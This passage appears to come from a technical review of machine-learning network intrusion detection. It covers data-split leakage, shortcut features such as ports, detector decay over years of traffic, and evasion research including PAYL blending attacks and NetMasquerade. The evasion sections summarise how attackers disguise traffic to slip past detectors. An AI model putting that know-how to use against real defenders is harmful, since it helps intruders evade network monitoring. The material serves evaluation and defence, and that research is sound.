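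The same researchers found a larger drop with an endpoint-disjoint split, in which the test set contains only servers that are missing from training. In a data set of encrypted lookups of website names, their classifier scored 98.66% on a random split and 79.61% on the endpoint-disjoint split. Ambiguous examples do not explain the drop, because identical flows with conflicting labels limited any classifier to 98.79% on the random split and 98.59% on the endpoint-disjoint split.

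A defender whose users will keep contacting the same few servers can expect results closer to the first score. The second score is the safer estimate for attack traffic, because an attacker can set up a new server.

Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, compared random splits with capture-disjoint splits on 3.6 million flows from a test network of internet-connected devices. The data came from 126 capture sessions with seven types of attack, plus separate benign traffic. They trained LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees, on four sets of features and repeated each run with three random seeds. Recall is the share of attacks that the detector catches, or one minus the false negative rate.

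| Features | Recall, capture-disjoint | Recall, random | Macro-F1, capture-disjoint | Macro-F1, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, ports, application data, host addresses | 80.60% | 93.49% | 88.36% | 87.99% |
| The same without host addresses | 79.65% | 93.65% | 88.07% | 88.00% |
| Behaviour only (volumes, timing, packet sizes) | 89.25% | 94.45% | 92.58% | 88.65% |
| Behaviour and timestamps | 99.86% | 99.42% | 99.28% | 99.57% |

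Random splitting raised recall by as much as 14 points, but macro-F1 fell or barely changed. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and macro-F1 averages the F1 for attacks and the F1 for benign traffic, so it can fall when a detector catches more attacks but also raises many more false alarms. With behaviour features alone, precision fell from 86.78% to 73.44%, which lowers the F1 for attacks from about 88% to about 83% even though recall rose.

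Roy and Minu attribute the gain in recall to leakage between flows of the same session. But leakage should also help a classifier recognise benign flows, so it does not explain why false alarms became more common. The mix of attacks in the test sets may explain more than leakage does. On behaviour features, LightGBM caught 99.94% of denial-of-service flows but only 35.66% of flows from ARP spoofing, in which a machine impersonates others on a local network to intercept their traffic. Overall recall in a capture-disjoint split therefore depends heavily on which sessions happen to be in the test set, whereas a random split of flows reproduces the attack mix of the whole data set. Weighting the capture-disjoint recall for each attack by that attack's frequency in the whole data set gives an overall recall of 94.4%, almost exactly what the random split produced.

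So the mix of attacks could account for the entire five-point gain on behaviour features and may account for part of the 14-point gain. The capture-disjoint macro-F1 on the first three feature sets also had a standard deviation of six to eight points across the three seeds, so a four-point difference in either direction means little. The experiment shows that the choice of split can change the result a great deal, but the evidence that leakage is the cause is weaker than the headline figure suggests.

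### Shortcut features

The timestamp row of the table shows a problem that a capture-disjoint split does not solve. The data set's creators recorded the types of attack one at a time, each in its own period. A decision tree can therefore learn that any suspicious flow from a certain afternoon is an attack, and this rule also works on other sessions from that afternoon. Adding timestamps raised LightGBM's recall on ARP spoofing from 35.66% to 99.50%. Random forests, which also use decision trees, reached only 47.59%, and a linear model gained nothing because it cannot single out separate periods.

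A feature like this is a shortcut feature, which predicts the label only because of how the data were collected. Host addresses can also be shortcut features. In this data set, one machine sent 99.50% of the attack flows other than ARP spoofing.

Cherepanov and colleagues tested how much a classifier relied on such features. They used ISCX VPN-nonVPN, a 2016 data set of traffic from laboratory members using common applications with and without an encrypted tunnel. A neural network classified packets by application with 93.62% accuracy, using the first 600 bytes of each packet with the addresses masked. When they also masked the ports, the sequence numbers and the acknowledgement numbers (which report what the other side has received) at test time, accuracy fell to 50.21%. A second model that received only the two port numbers and the sequence number reached 93.28%.

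After retraining without the masked fields, the network reached 91.12%. The remaining bytes therefore held nearly enough information, at least for this test, and the first network had relied on the ports and sequence numbers because they were easier to use. The fall to 50% probably overstates that reliance a little, because the first network had not been trained on blanked fields. The 91.12% may still be inflated, because the packets may contain traces of the recording outside the four masked fields.

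The same researchers found that, on average, 87% of the combinations of source port, destination port and protocol occurred with only one application. Many combinations would be unique by chance even if applications didn't prefer particular ports, because an operating system typically picks the source port from tens of thousands of values and most applications in the data set had fewer than 2,000 combinations. Such a combination identifies a flow already seen in training almost perfectly but doesn't help classify a new one, so the shortcut works only if packets of the same flow are in both the training and the test data.

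Researchers have known about such defects for years. CIC-IDS-2017 contains five days of traffic from a network with 25 simulated employees, including attacks made with 15 tools. Jerabek and colleagues recount that Lanvin and colleagues later found inconsistent timestamps, wrong labels and duplicate flows in it. Lanvin and colleagues released a corrected version, but most researchers still use the original. Liu and colleagues audited the data set and its 2018 successor in 2022, and Parkar and colleagues report that the corrected labels lowered published accuracies by up to 3%. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, by Arp and colleagues, appeared the same year. Roy and Minu credit it with identifying biased sampling, test data that influence training, and spurious correlations as leading reasons why results do not replicate.

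Some attacks in CIC-IDS-2017 also cannot be distinguished from benign traffic by their packet sequences. Jerabek and colleagues found that 52.4% of its attack flows had an identical benign counterpart, and they estimate that a detector that flags every such sequence would have a false positive rate of at least 9.12%. But they also calculate that a classifier that always chose the more common label for each sequence could reach 99.97% accuracy, so one label probably outnumbers the other heavily in most of these groups. The false positive rate reaches 9% only when the detector must also catch the last few attacks.

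Newer methods that use representation learning, in which a neural network derives its own features from traffic, have drawn similar criticism. *The Sweet Danger of Sugar* (2025), which the encrypted-traffic paper *SEROA* (2026) cites, set out to debunk representation learning in this field.

### Evading a detector by changing a port

Shortcut features matter to an attacker because the sender chooses many of them. A hypothetical laboratory data set has 8,000 benign flows and 2,000 flows from an intruder's remote-control program. The program contacts its operator on port 4444 in 1,980 of the 2,000 attack flows because the person who ran the experiment left it at that setting. Eight benign flows use the same port. The program also contacts its operator at regular intervals, which is part of how it works. A rule based on this timing would catch 90% of the attack flows and flag 2% of the benign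 ones.

1. The rule "port 4444 means attack" misses 20 attacks and flags 8 benign flows. That is 28 errors in 10,000, or 99.72% accuracy.
2. The timing rule misses 200 attacks and flags 160 benign flows, which makes 360 errors and 96.4% accuracy. A learner that minimises errors picks the port.
3. Adding the timing rule to the port rule would catch 18 of the 20 remaining attacks but flag about 160 more benign flows. The total would rise from 28 errors to about 170, so the learner leaves timing out.
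4. The intruder now sets the program to port 443, which ordinary encrypted web traffic uses. The detector misses every attack flow, and its false negative rate goes from 1% to 100%.

The intruder has changed one setting, and the program does what it did before. The timing rule would still catch 90% of the flows. To evade the rule, the intruder would have to make the program contact its operator irregularly or less often, which may make it slower to respond.

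A stricter split would not have revealed the weakness. The same script used the same port on every day of the recording and against every victim, so accuracy would be about 99.7% whether the split was random, time-based or endpoint-disjoint.

Other shortcut features are about as easy to change. A sender picks the source port and the initial sequence number. An intruder who controls both ends of a connection can also pick the destination port and the other side's sequence numbers. An attacker needs another machine to change the source address, but can change the timestamp just by waiting. The attacker may not need to know what the detector has learned. Many firewalls let port 443 through, so attackers have a reason to use it anyway. Anyone can also download a public benchmark, train a similar classifier and look for its shortcuts.

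(Neither the masking experiment nor Roy and Minu's comparison of features involved an attacker who sent altered traffic. They show that classifiers rely on fields like these, and the step from there to evasion is an inference, though a short one.)

### What stricter splits cost

Defenders can drop the suspect fields, which may help even without an attacker. In Roy and Minu's capture-disjoint tests, LightGBM's macro-F1 rose from 88.36% to 92.58% without the addresses, ports and application data, although the spread between seeds was larger than the gain. However, recall fell from 27.78% to zero on DNS beaconing, in which an infected machine hides messages to its operator in lookups of website names. Roy and Minu think the classifier had only memorised the attacker's address. Each of these lookups looks ordinary by itself, so detecting the attack probably requires examining many flows together.

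Splitting by time is stricter, but it requires reliable timestamps and a recording long enough to divide, and Jerabek and colleagues found such data sets relatively scarce. If each type of attack has its own day, as in Roy and Minu's data, a split by date puts some types entirely into the test set. Pekár and colleagues describe doing this deliberately, in an out-of-distribution split, to check whether a classifier rejects unknown kinds of traffic. This is harder than recognising a known attack on a later day, and a poor score on one task does not imply a poor score on the other.

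A strict split also leaves fewer independent test cases. Roy and Minu had only six sessions with SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a web form. Setting aside 20% of them leaves one or two for the test, even if those contain thousands of flows. A random split hides how small the effective sample is. Rare attacks can be scarce even without a strict split. Parkar and colleagues report perfect scores on an attack with three test windows and on another with nine, and advise caution about both. Even if the windows were independent, detecting all three would be compatible at the 95% level with a true recall as low as 37%, and detecting all nine with a recall as low as 72%.

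*Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues, 2026) reviews this literature and recommends chronological splits, scaling based on training data alone, and tests on data sets from other networks. It reports that many published gains disappear under these conditions. It also recommends tests with hostile inputs.

Splitting an existing recording, by any method, cannot replace such tests. A benchmark's creators ran the attack tools before anyone trained the detector, so the attacks cannot be a response to what it learned. A time-based split shows how well a detector performs after changes that happened independently of it, such as Google's new certificates.

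A tester can partly address this by altering the test attacks. In the port example, the tester would only need to give every attack flow a port drawn from the benign traffic and measure the false negative rate again. This takes very little work and would have exposed the port rule. Timing and packet sizes are harder to alter, because the attack tool must be able to send the altered flow and the attack must still work. Editing a column in a table of features does not guarantee either, so the tester has to modify the tool and record new traffic.

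## Classifiers tested on years of later traffic

A classifier that nobody updates makes more mistakes as traffic changes, even if no attacker reacts to it. Most traffic recordings last only days or weeks. In tests on the few longer ones, results range from classifiers that lose a few percentage points of accuracy in two months to detectors that rate attacks as more normal than harmless traffic.

### Ten years of honeypot traffic

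The longest test uses Kyoto-2006+, a recording of traffic to 348 honeypots at Kyoto University from November 2006 to December 2015. Each connection has 14 features, such as its duration, the service it used and the number of bytes sent. *AnoShift* (Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues, 2022) trained anomaly detectors on traffic from 2006 to 2010 and tested them on three test sets. The IID set contains other traffic from the same years, the NEAR set covers 2011 to 2013, and the FAR set covers 2014 and 2015.

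They scored the detectors by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal connection. A perfect detector reaches 100% and guessing gives 50%. These are seven of the eleven detectors:

| Detector | What makes a connection anomalous | IID | NEAR | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM | Lies outside a boundary around the training data | 76.86 | 71.43 | 49.57 |
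| Isolation forest | A few random cuts separate it from the rest | 86.09 | 75.26 | 27.16 |
| Local outlier factor | Has sparser surroundings than its neighbours | 91.50 | 79.29 | 34.96 |
| COPOD | Has extreme feature values | 85.62 | 54.24 | 50.42 |
| Deep SVDD | Lies far from the centre of a learned representation | 92.67 | 87.00 | 34.53 |
| Autoencoder | A neural network compresses and rebuilds it badly | 81.00 | 44.06 | 19.96 |
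| BERT | A small language model guesses its hidden features badly | 84.54 | 86.05 | 28.15 |

The IID scores don't predict which detectors will keep working on later traffic. COPOD and BERT start about a point apart, but three years later COPOD is close to guessing, while BERT has lost nothing. By 2014, none of the eleven detectors does noticeably better than guessing.

Several do much worse. An isolation forest had a ROC-AUC of 27%, and reversing its output would have raised that to 73%, so it still separates the two classes but tends to rate normal traffic as more anomalous than attacks. Dragoi and colleagues found the reason by measuring how much the traffic differed between years. In 2014 and 2015, normal traffic was far from the normal traffic in the training years, while attacks were quite close to it. A detector that flags whatever departs from the old normal traffic will therefore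 flag the new normal traffic and accept the new attacks. Changing the alarm threshold does not fix this, because a ROC-AUC below 50% means that, averaged over all thresholds, the detector flags a larger share of normal traffic than of attacks.

Much of the drop probably comes from one event. Dragoi and colleagues suggest that one root cause was the rise in the share of DNS traffic (lookups of website names) from 4% in 2013 to 37% in 2014. Month by month, the BERT detector got slowly worse at recognising normal traffic, then failed abruptly just before the FAR period. The FAR scores are therefore weak evidence of how fast detectors degrade in general, since another network might go through a similar change in the second year or not at all.

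Honeypots are also a poor stand-in for an office network. They start no connections of their own, so almost everything that reaches them counts as malicious, and 89.5% of the recorded connections are anomalies. ROC-AUC does not depend on that proportion, but it does depend on what the two classes contain. The normal class lacks much of what makes ordinary networks variable, such as video calls and nightly backups. The attacks come from people and programs that contact unfamiliar machines, while an intruder who logs in with a stolen password may never touch a honeypot.

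Dragoi and colleagues also chose this recording partly because it drifts. They examined system logs too, but found no clear shift over time and left them out. Their result therefore shows how badly a fixed detector can fail, but not how often this happens.

### A year on a national network

*CESNET-TLS-Year22* (Hynek, Luxemburk and colleagues, 2024) contains encrypted web traffic recorded throughout 2022 on the Czech national research network, which serves around half a million people at universities, hospitals and public offices. The task is to identify which of 180 web services a flow belongs to from the sizes, directions and timing of its first 30 packets. The data set can be used to measure how quickly a classifier of ordinary traffic goes out of date, since the task does not involve detecting attacks.

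A separate neural network was trained on each week of the year and tested on the weeks that followed. Average accuracy fell from 97.2% on held-out traffic from the training week to 96.3% one week later and 90.5% eight weeks later, more than tripling the error rate.

As operators of the network, they could explain most of the sudden drops:

| Week of 2022 | What changed |
|---|---|
| 6 | A link to a partner network came back after almost two months, which raised the share of Google services |
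| 10 | New software on the monitoring probes |
| 27 and 33 | Start and end of the summer holidays |
| 44 and 49 | Autumn holidays, and the run-up to Christmas |

The drop in week 10, by far the largest, came from a change in how the traffic was recorded. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February, denial-of-service attacks on the network produced so many flow records that the probes lost data. The operators installed new software that, among other things, left out retransmitted packets (second copies of packets that got lost on the way). The same connection now produced a different record, and the classifiers stopped recognising it. Hynek and colleagues advise against training before this change and testing after it. In their own average for the eighth week, eight of the 44 models were trained and tested this way, so the average somewhat overstates how fast the models aged naturally.

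It was also uneven across services. Soukup, Plny and colleagues (2025), in *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark*, compared each day's feature values with those in the training data and detected drift at least once in 83 of 159 services, and more than nine times in 28 of them. The sizes of the first and fourth packets and the direction of the fourth drifted most often. Soukup and colleagues attribute this to servers replacing their certificates, which they send at the start of a connection. The Google certificate change described earlier fits this explanation but comes from a different dataset, *CESNET-QUIC22* (Luxemburk, Hynek and colleagues, 2023), which covers a month of QUIC traffic.

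Soukup and colleagues trained a decision-tree classifier on the first week and never updated it. Its mean F1 over the year was 0.55. A copy they retrained whenever they detected drift, 33 times in all, reached 0.86. The gap overstates the effect of natural ageing because the year includes the probe update. Removing the 28 unstable services raised the retrained copy's F1 to 0.91 but did not improve the fixed one, because the update had affected most services.

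Abbasi (2026), in *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers*, avoided the problem by leaving out the first ten weeks. He trained small neural networks, meant for cheap monitoring hardware, to recognise 102 services from four weeks of spring traffic. He also measured how well they told these services from 19 others withheld from training, using ROC-AUC, which here is the probability that the network rates a flow from a known service as more familiar than one from an unknown service.

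| Weeks after training | Macro-F1, known services | Telling known from unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.902 | 0.854 |
| 7.5 | 0.880 | 0.858 |
| 11.5 | 0.848 | 0.846 |
| 19.5 | 0.747 | 0.818 |
| 27.5 | 0.724 | 0.806 |
| 35.3 | 0.687 | 0.793 |

Macro-F1 averages over all the services equally, so a small one counts as much as Google. Almost half of the loss occurred between the third and fourth readings, when the summer holidays began and ended. The score did not recover after the universities reopened, so holiday traffic cannot explain all of the loss. New services cannot explain all of it either, because 177 of the 180 services in the data set appear in every week. Traffic from familiar services must have changed. A group of five larger networks, with 112 times as many parameters in total, was more accurate on average, but its ability to detect unknown services declined slightly faster.

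This is probably the best available measurement of natural ageing, since Abbasi fixed the design before computing any test results and the probe update doesn't affect it. But the rate depends on the task. *When Handshakes Go Dark* (2026) reports on another encrypted-traffic classifier, which only had to distinguish ten services. Its macro-F1 was 75.16% after nearly a year on the same network, even though it was trained before the probe update.

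Short tests can miss the decay. On the QUIC recording, the classifier in *When Handshakes Go Dark* lost 10.14 points in three weeks. *The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (2026) trained on the earliest 70% of the same recording and found that macro-F1 rose slightly over the last six days, from 0.768 to 0.791. The results probably differ because Google's change came early in the month, so the longer training period already included it. The second paper withdraws its claim of resistance to drift because a four-week recording cannot support one.

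### An intrusion detector that fails within weeks

Recognising web services is only indirectly related to catching intruders. Michel, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis*, measured how an intrusion detector's performance decayed on UGR16, a dataset of about five weeks of real network traffic from the summer of 2016. Labelled attacks make up less than 2% of the data. The team trained a decision-tree detector on the first two days, using six basic features such as bytes, duration and port numbers, and did not update it afterwards.

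They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the predicted labels match the true ones perfectly and 0 if the two are unrelated. When training and test data came from the same few days, the detector averaged 0.93, though the split was random, so copies of the same traffic in both sets may have raised the score. Without retraining, the detector fell to 0.03 in the second half of the third week. A detector retrained on each preceding segment of traffic fell to 0.05 at the same point, so having recent data did not help when the change was abrupt.

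The fixed detector did better with added features that describe which groups of machines communicate with each other, still scoring 0.42 at that point. Such features may stay useful longer because an attacker who scans a network has to contact many ports, no matter how the traffic looks otherwise.

The experiment shows when the change happened but not what changed. With so few attacks in the data, a different mix of attacks could produce the same collapse as a change in benign traffic. Michel and colleagues also required a data set on which performance declines over time, so theirs is another case selected for showing a decline.

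### Which changes cause which errors

The clearest experimental evidence concerns new protocol versions. Li, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *The Colossus with Feet of Clay*, visited 195 websites 120 times with the usual method of agreeing on an encryption key and 120 times with a newer one designed to withstand quantum computers. They alternated between the two methods and kept the browser, location and scripts the same. With the newer method, the browser sends 1,216 bytes of key data instead of 32, which changes the sizes and positions of later packets.

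Classifiers trained to recognise the websites from the old traffic were far less accurate on the new traffic. A method based on cumulative packet sizes fell from 77% to 19% accuracy, and two large pretrained networks fell from 93% to 63% and from 100% to 36%. After training on the new traffic, the two networks were about as accurate as before, so the new traffic still contained information that identified the websites, in a different form. Li and colleagues note that recent browsers use the method used in the new traffic by default. *Drift-oriented Self-evolving Encrypted Traffic Application Classification for Actual Network Environment* (2025) lists earlier changes of this kind, including the arrival of QUIC, which made classifiers for the older encrypted web traffic useless.

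New protocols and applications mainly cause false alarms in an anomaly detector, because harmless traffic no longer looks like the training data. A detector trained on labelled attacks can raise false alarms or miss attacks, depending on which side of its decision boundary the new traffic falls.

A change in class proportions leaves both error rates the same only if the mix of traffic within each class stays the same, and in practice that mix changes too. Suppose a detector flags 0.1% of web browsing and 2% of backups. If backups make up a tenth of the benign flows and browsing makes up the rest, the false positive rate is 0.29%. During a holiday, when people stop browsing but backups continue, backups might make up 40% of benign flows. The false positive rate would then roughly triple to 0.86%, even though the detector still flags the same share of browsing and the same share of backups.

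New kinds of attack mainly cause false negatives. A detector trained on labelled examples has no examples of the new kind, and an anomaly detector misses new attacks that resemble its model of normal traffic.

### How an attacker can use the decay

An attacker can profit from all this without sending anything to influence the model. One way is to choose the right day. Suppose a network carries a million benign flows a day, its detector flags 0.1% of them, and its analysts can check 1,000 alarms. Then a browser update moves 5% of the flows to a new protocol version, and the detector flags a fifth of those:

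950,000 × 0.001 + 50,000 × 0.2 = 10,950 alarms

The day before the update, the analysts would have found an intruder whose attack set off one alarm. If they now pick 1,000 alarms at random, they have about a 9% chance of finding the intruder. The detector's false negative rate has not changed, and the intruder only needed to know the date of the update, which browser makers usually announce. If the analysts silence all alarms about the new protocol, the intruder can use that protocol too.

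Michel and colleagues argue that a defender who waits to measure drift will always react late to an adversary who chooses when it happens, but they did not test such an adversary. The events of March 2022 suggest that an attacker might even cause the drift. The floods led the Czech operators to change their probes, and the new probes broke the classifiers, though nothing indicates that anybody intended this.

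Attackers can also use methods newer than the training data. The Kyoto results come closest to testing this, because the attacks of 2014 and 2015 came from real attackers and the detectors ranked them as fairly normal. But those attackers weren't trying to exploit outdated detectors, and the jump in DNS traffic makes it hard to say how much of the failure new methods caused. Michel and colleagues state that attackers adopt new tools as soon as they become available and change tactics because defenders track them, which is plausible, but they didn't measure it either.

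A third option is to send the traffic through a service that the model does not recognise, for example by copying stolen files to an obscure storage site. Abbasi's measurements are the most relevant here. If the defender sets the threshold so that 95% of flows from known services pass as known, an average of 63% of flows from unknown services also pass with the large networks, and 67% with a small one. Known and unknown services become harder to tell apart as the models age. The unknown services in this experiment were ordinary ones, such as search and social media sites, so Abbasi measured how often the models mistake unknown services for known ones but did not test an intruder exploiting this.

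### Late and expensive labels

Retraining helped a great deal on the Czech data, but Soukup and colleagues could immediately label every flow correctly with almost no effort, because the first message of each connection contained the web service's name in readable form. Attack traffic has no such field identifying it as an attack, and newer encryption is starting to hide the service names.

For attacks, somebody has to investigate, and the answer may come weeks after the traffic. Hynek and colleagues' averages give a rough idea of what the delay costs. Between the first and eighth weeks, accuracy fell by about 0.8 points a week. If labels arrive immediately and the defender retrains every four weeks, the training data are two weeks old on average, and accuracy is about 95.5%. If labels take four weeks, the data are six weeks old on average and accuracy is about 92%. Retraining every day would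 only raise this to about 94%, because a model cannot be more up to date than its labels. (An intrusion detector may age faster or slower than a classifier of web services, but the same limit applies.)

Labeling also takes analysts' time. At five minutes per flow, checking 10,000 randomly chosen flows takes more than 800 hours, and if one flow in 10,000 is an attack, the sample will contain one attack on average. Analysts therefore mostly check flows the detector has already flagged. Attacks the detector misses get no label, or go into the next training set as benign traffic.

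So a defender can either wait for reliable labels and use an outdated model in the meantime, or retrain promptly on recent, unchecked traffic, some of which may come from an attacker.

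## Attack traffic shaped to match a payload model

An attacker can evade even a detector trained on recent, correctly labelled traffic by sending a kind of traffic that its training data did not contain. A well-documented early case involves PAYL, an anomaly detector described in *Anomalous Payload-based Network Intrusion Detection* (Wang and Stolfo, 2004) and designed to catch worms and similar attacks by the content of their packets.

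### How PAYL scores a packet

A byte has 256 possible values, and PAYL measures what share of a payload each value makes up. In training it records the mean and the standard deviation of each share, with separate models for different ports and packet lengths. It then gives every new payload an anomaly score:

score = Σ |observed share − mean share| / (standard deviation + α)

The sum runs over all 256 byte values. The smoothing constant α, which Wang and Stolfo set to 0.001, prevents division by zero when a byte value never occurred in training. In tests on their own department's web traffic, they used an alarm threshold of 256, which lets each byte value's frequency differ from its mean by about one standard deviation.

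Because of the division, an attack can deviate further from the mean for the same score when the training traffic is varied. Suppose a byte value makes up about 6% of every payload in training, with a standard deviation of 0.005. If its share of an attack payload differs from the mean by 0.02, that byte value scores 0.02/0.006, or 3.3. Now suppose the training traffic mixes two kinds of payload in equal numbers, and the byte value makes up 8.0% of one kind and 4.2% of the other. The mean is still about 6%, but the standard deviation is 0.019, and the same deviation scores only 1.0. The share would have to differ from the mean by 0.067 to score 3.3 again.

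Byte values that never occurred in training stand out most. Their standard deviation is zero, so if they make up 2% of a payload, they add 20 to its score, and at 26% they alone push it over the threshold. Requests to a web server are mostly readable text, while the machine code in an attack uses many other byte values.

On a public benchmark from 1999, PAYL detected 57 of 97 attacks with a false positive rate below 1% on each port. It did best on web traffic, where it detected almost every attack at a false positive rate of about 0.1%. But ordinary drift also triggered alarms. A model trained on the department's traffic from August 2003 flagged 1.3% of the packets from September, largely because people had started uploading PDF files. Adding the September traffic to the training data would stop most of these alarms but also widen the standard deviations.

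Wang and Stolfo claimed that PAYL resists mimicry, in which an attacker imitates normal traffic. They argued that the attacker wouldn't know the distribution of normal traffic to the victim and would have to eavesdrop for a long time to learn it. But PAYL ignores byte order. A web request and a random shuffle of the same bytes get the same score, so an attacker only has to match the byte frequencies.

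### The blending attack

In *Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (2006), Fogla, Sharif and colleagues showed how an attacker could do this. Polymorphic worms already encrypted themselves differently in every copy, which defeats signatures, but PAYL can flag the encrypted bytes as unusual. A blending attack replaces its bytes with ones that are common in normal traffic, then adds padding to match the normal byte frequencies. The attack's decoder reverses the replacement on the victim's machine. Some parts of the attack can't be changed, so the padding must compensate for them too. If a byte value is twice as common in the disguised attack as in normal traffic, the padding must at least double the packet's length to match the normal frequencies exactly.

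The attacker has to know which algorithm the detector uses and needs a sample of normal traffic to the target. Fogla and colleagues assumed that the attacker already controlled a machine that communicates with the target and could observe this traffic. An attacker who knows what service the target runs could also generate ordinary requests. The attacker doesn't need to know the exact alarm threshold, because they can estimate it from the false positive rates that defenders usually tolerate.

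They trained PAYL on 14 days of web traffic to their department, about 4.4 million packets, and gave the attacker traffic from the following day. The attack exploited a flaw in Microsoft's media server software. They tested two versions of PAYL, one modeling single bytes and the other pairs of adjacent bytes. The attacker's estimate of normal traffic settled after 8 to 14 packets for single bytes and 18 to 40 for pairs, so the attacker didn't need to eavesdrop for as long as Wang and Stolfo had expected.

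The comparison attacks came from CLET, an existing tool that adds padding but does not replace bytes. With 1,460-byte packets, every CLET attack scored at least 355 on the single-byte version. A blended attack in one packet of that length scored below 239.

An attacker can lower the score further by spreading the attack over several packets, which leaves more room for padding in each. PAYL scores each packet as an independent example. The table gives the smallest number of packets that evaded each version of PAYL, for each packet length and false positive rate that the defender accepts.

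| False positive rate | 418 bytes: single / pairs | 730 bytes: single / pairs | 1,460 bytes: single / pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 / 12 | 5 / 5 | 3 / 2 |
| 1% | 12 / 8 | 2 / 3 | 3 / 2 |
| 0.1% | 5 / 6 | 2 / 3 | 1 / 1 |
| 0.01% | 5 / 5 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 1 |

Fogla and colleagues tried two ways of replacing bytes, using either a single code for the whole attack or a separate code for each packet. The attack came closest to failing with 418-byte packets at a false positive rate of 10%, where only one of the two methods evaded each version of PAYL. But the department received about 311,000 packets with content a day, so a defender who accepted that rate would get about 31,000 false alarms daily.

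Splitting the attack had little downside here, because exploiting the flaw already required about 10 kilobytes of data. Seventeen packets of 418 bytes come to about 7 kilobytes. An attack that has to fit into one short request would have much less room.

Fogla and colleagues' evidence consists of anomaly scores, and they do not report that a blended attack took over a live machine. They tested only the first version of PAYL, but expected the attack to work on the improved version in Wang, Cretu and Stolfo's *Anomalous Payload-based Worm Detection and Signature Generation* if the attacker had more normal traffic to learn from. Wang and Stolfo's argument may still hold for a worm that spreads blindly, if normal traffic differs enough between sites, but not for an intruder who can observe the traffic to a particular target.

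### Changing a flow record or changing the traffic

PAYL needs unencrypted payloads. Many current detectors use packet sizes and timing instead, which an attacker can also imitate. But much of the research on evading these detectors only alters the numbers in a flow record, without generating the traffic that would produce them.

An attacker can't edit the record directly, because the defender computes it from the packets. Its numbers also constrain one another. A flow of ten packets, none larger than 500 bytes, cannot contain 15,000 bytes. Even if the numbers are consistent, the altered flow may no longer do any harm. *A Three-Axis Stress Test* illustrates the problem. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) moves the alterable features x of an attack flow towards the benign average μ:

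x′ = x + ε·(μ − x)

At ε = 1, all attacks have the same values for these features as the average benign flow, so a detector can hardly be expected to recognise them from those features. But an attacker may have no way of sending such traffic. A flood, for example, needs more packets than an average web visit. The paper acknowledges that its altered flows may not be feasible, and *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) likewise presents its results as a test of the model's sensitivity, not of real attacks.

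*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) defends such tests. It argues that an attacker could plausibly produce small feature changes by modestly adjusting timing, size or packet counts, and that testing against an attacker with full knowledge of the model gives an upper bound on its vulnerability. But the bound only covers changes of the size tested. Inserting one packet can change many features at once by more than that, so a detector that passes the test may still fail against real traffic. Tests on feature values can therefore overstate or understate the danger.

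### Evasion with altered packets

In *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026) compared the two approaches directly. Their detectors divide traffic into two-second windows and compute five features for each, such as the number of packets and the average gap between them. Their timing attack shifts packets across the boundary between windows. It doesn't need access to the detector or a sample of benign traffic, and it keeps each shift within the flow's normal variation in timing. They changed the timestamps in recorded traffic and recomputed the features, but did not send the packets.

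Success varied widely with the type of attack. In one kind of denial-of-service attack, which keeps connections open with very little traffic, shifts of up to one second allowed 96% of the windows that a neural network had previously detected to escape detection. Some of these windows escaped because the shift had left them empty, with no record to classify. Against floods, scans and password guessing in another data set, the success rate was at most about 1%.

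On backdoor traffic (an intruder's hidden access to a machine), the timing attack succeeded for 22% of windows against a random forest. An attack that changed the feature values directly did better, but it needed 29,120 queries to the detector. Across the feature-changing attacks, roughly 44% to 67% of the altered windows failed a check that their values were arithmetically consistent. That range may be too high, because 3% to 15% of the timing attack's backdoor windows also failed the check, even though Ennaji and colleagues had computed those windows' features from actual packets.

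The strongest results with packets that somebody actually sent come from Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems*. Their system, NetMasquerade, first learns typical packet sizes and delays from over a million flows of public backbone traffic. It then learns by trial and error which delays to change and where to insert extra packets that the receiving machine will discard. Its only feedback is whether the detector blocks the flow. Liu and colleagues replayed 12 recorded attacks on a test network with at most ten changes per flow, and compared the results with random changes:

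| Detector | Random delays | Random delays and extra packets | NetMasquerade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper (frequency analysis of packet sequences) | 10.9% | 52.2% | 98.8% |
| FlowLens (distributions of packet features) | 18.0% | 52.9% | 97.2% |
| NetBeacon (decision trees in network switches) | 19.4% | 39.2% | 98.1% |
| Recurrent neural network | 12.6% | 44.9% | 97.8% |
| Neural network on flow statistics | 22.2% | 50.3% | 96.3% |
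| Kitsune (autoencoders on packet statistics) | 11.7% | 41.6% | 91.8% |

Under attack by NetMasquerade, the detectors' false negative rates averaged 96.65%, and the lowest rate for any combination of attack and detector was 74.75%. Evasion by altering packets therefore works in practice, not only in theory. These results do not establish that altering packets is generally more effective than altering features, because the studies used different detectors and data.

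It is less certain whether the altered traffic still works as an attack. Liu and colleagues measured the bandwidth of two floods and found that the alterations barely changed it. This is good evidence that the altered floods still work, because floods do their damage through volume. The finding does not apply to spam or attacks on websites, because a replayed recording cannot adapt to a live victim's replies.

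NetMasquerade also depends on a detector that visibly blocks traffic. It typically needs 1,000 to 2,000 probes, which Liu and colleagues argue is too little traffic to trigger common scanning alarms. Against NetBeacon, it reached 36% of its final success rate with 200 probes and 89% with 1,000. Other attacks need no probing. TANTRA, a 2022 attack described by Ennaji and colleagues, uses a recording of the target network's benign traffic to give attack packets typical delays. It evaded three anomaly detectors 99.99% of the time on average.

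### Richer features

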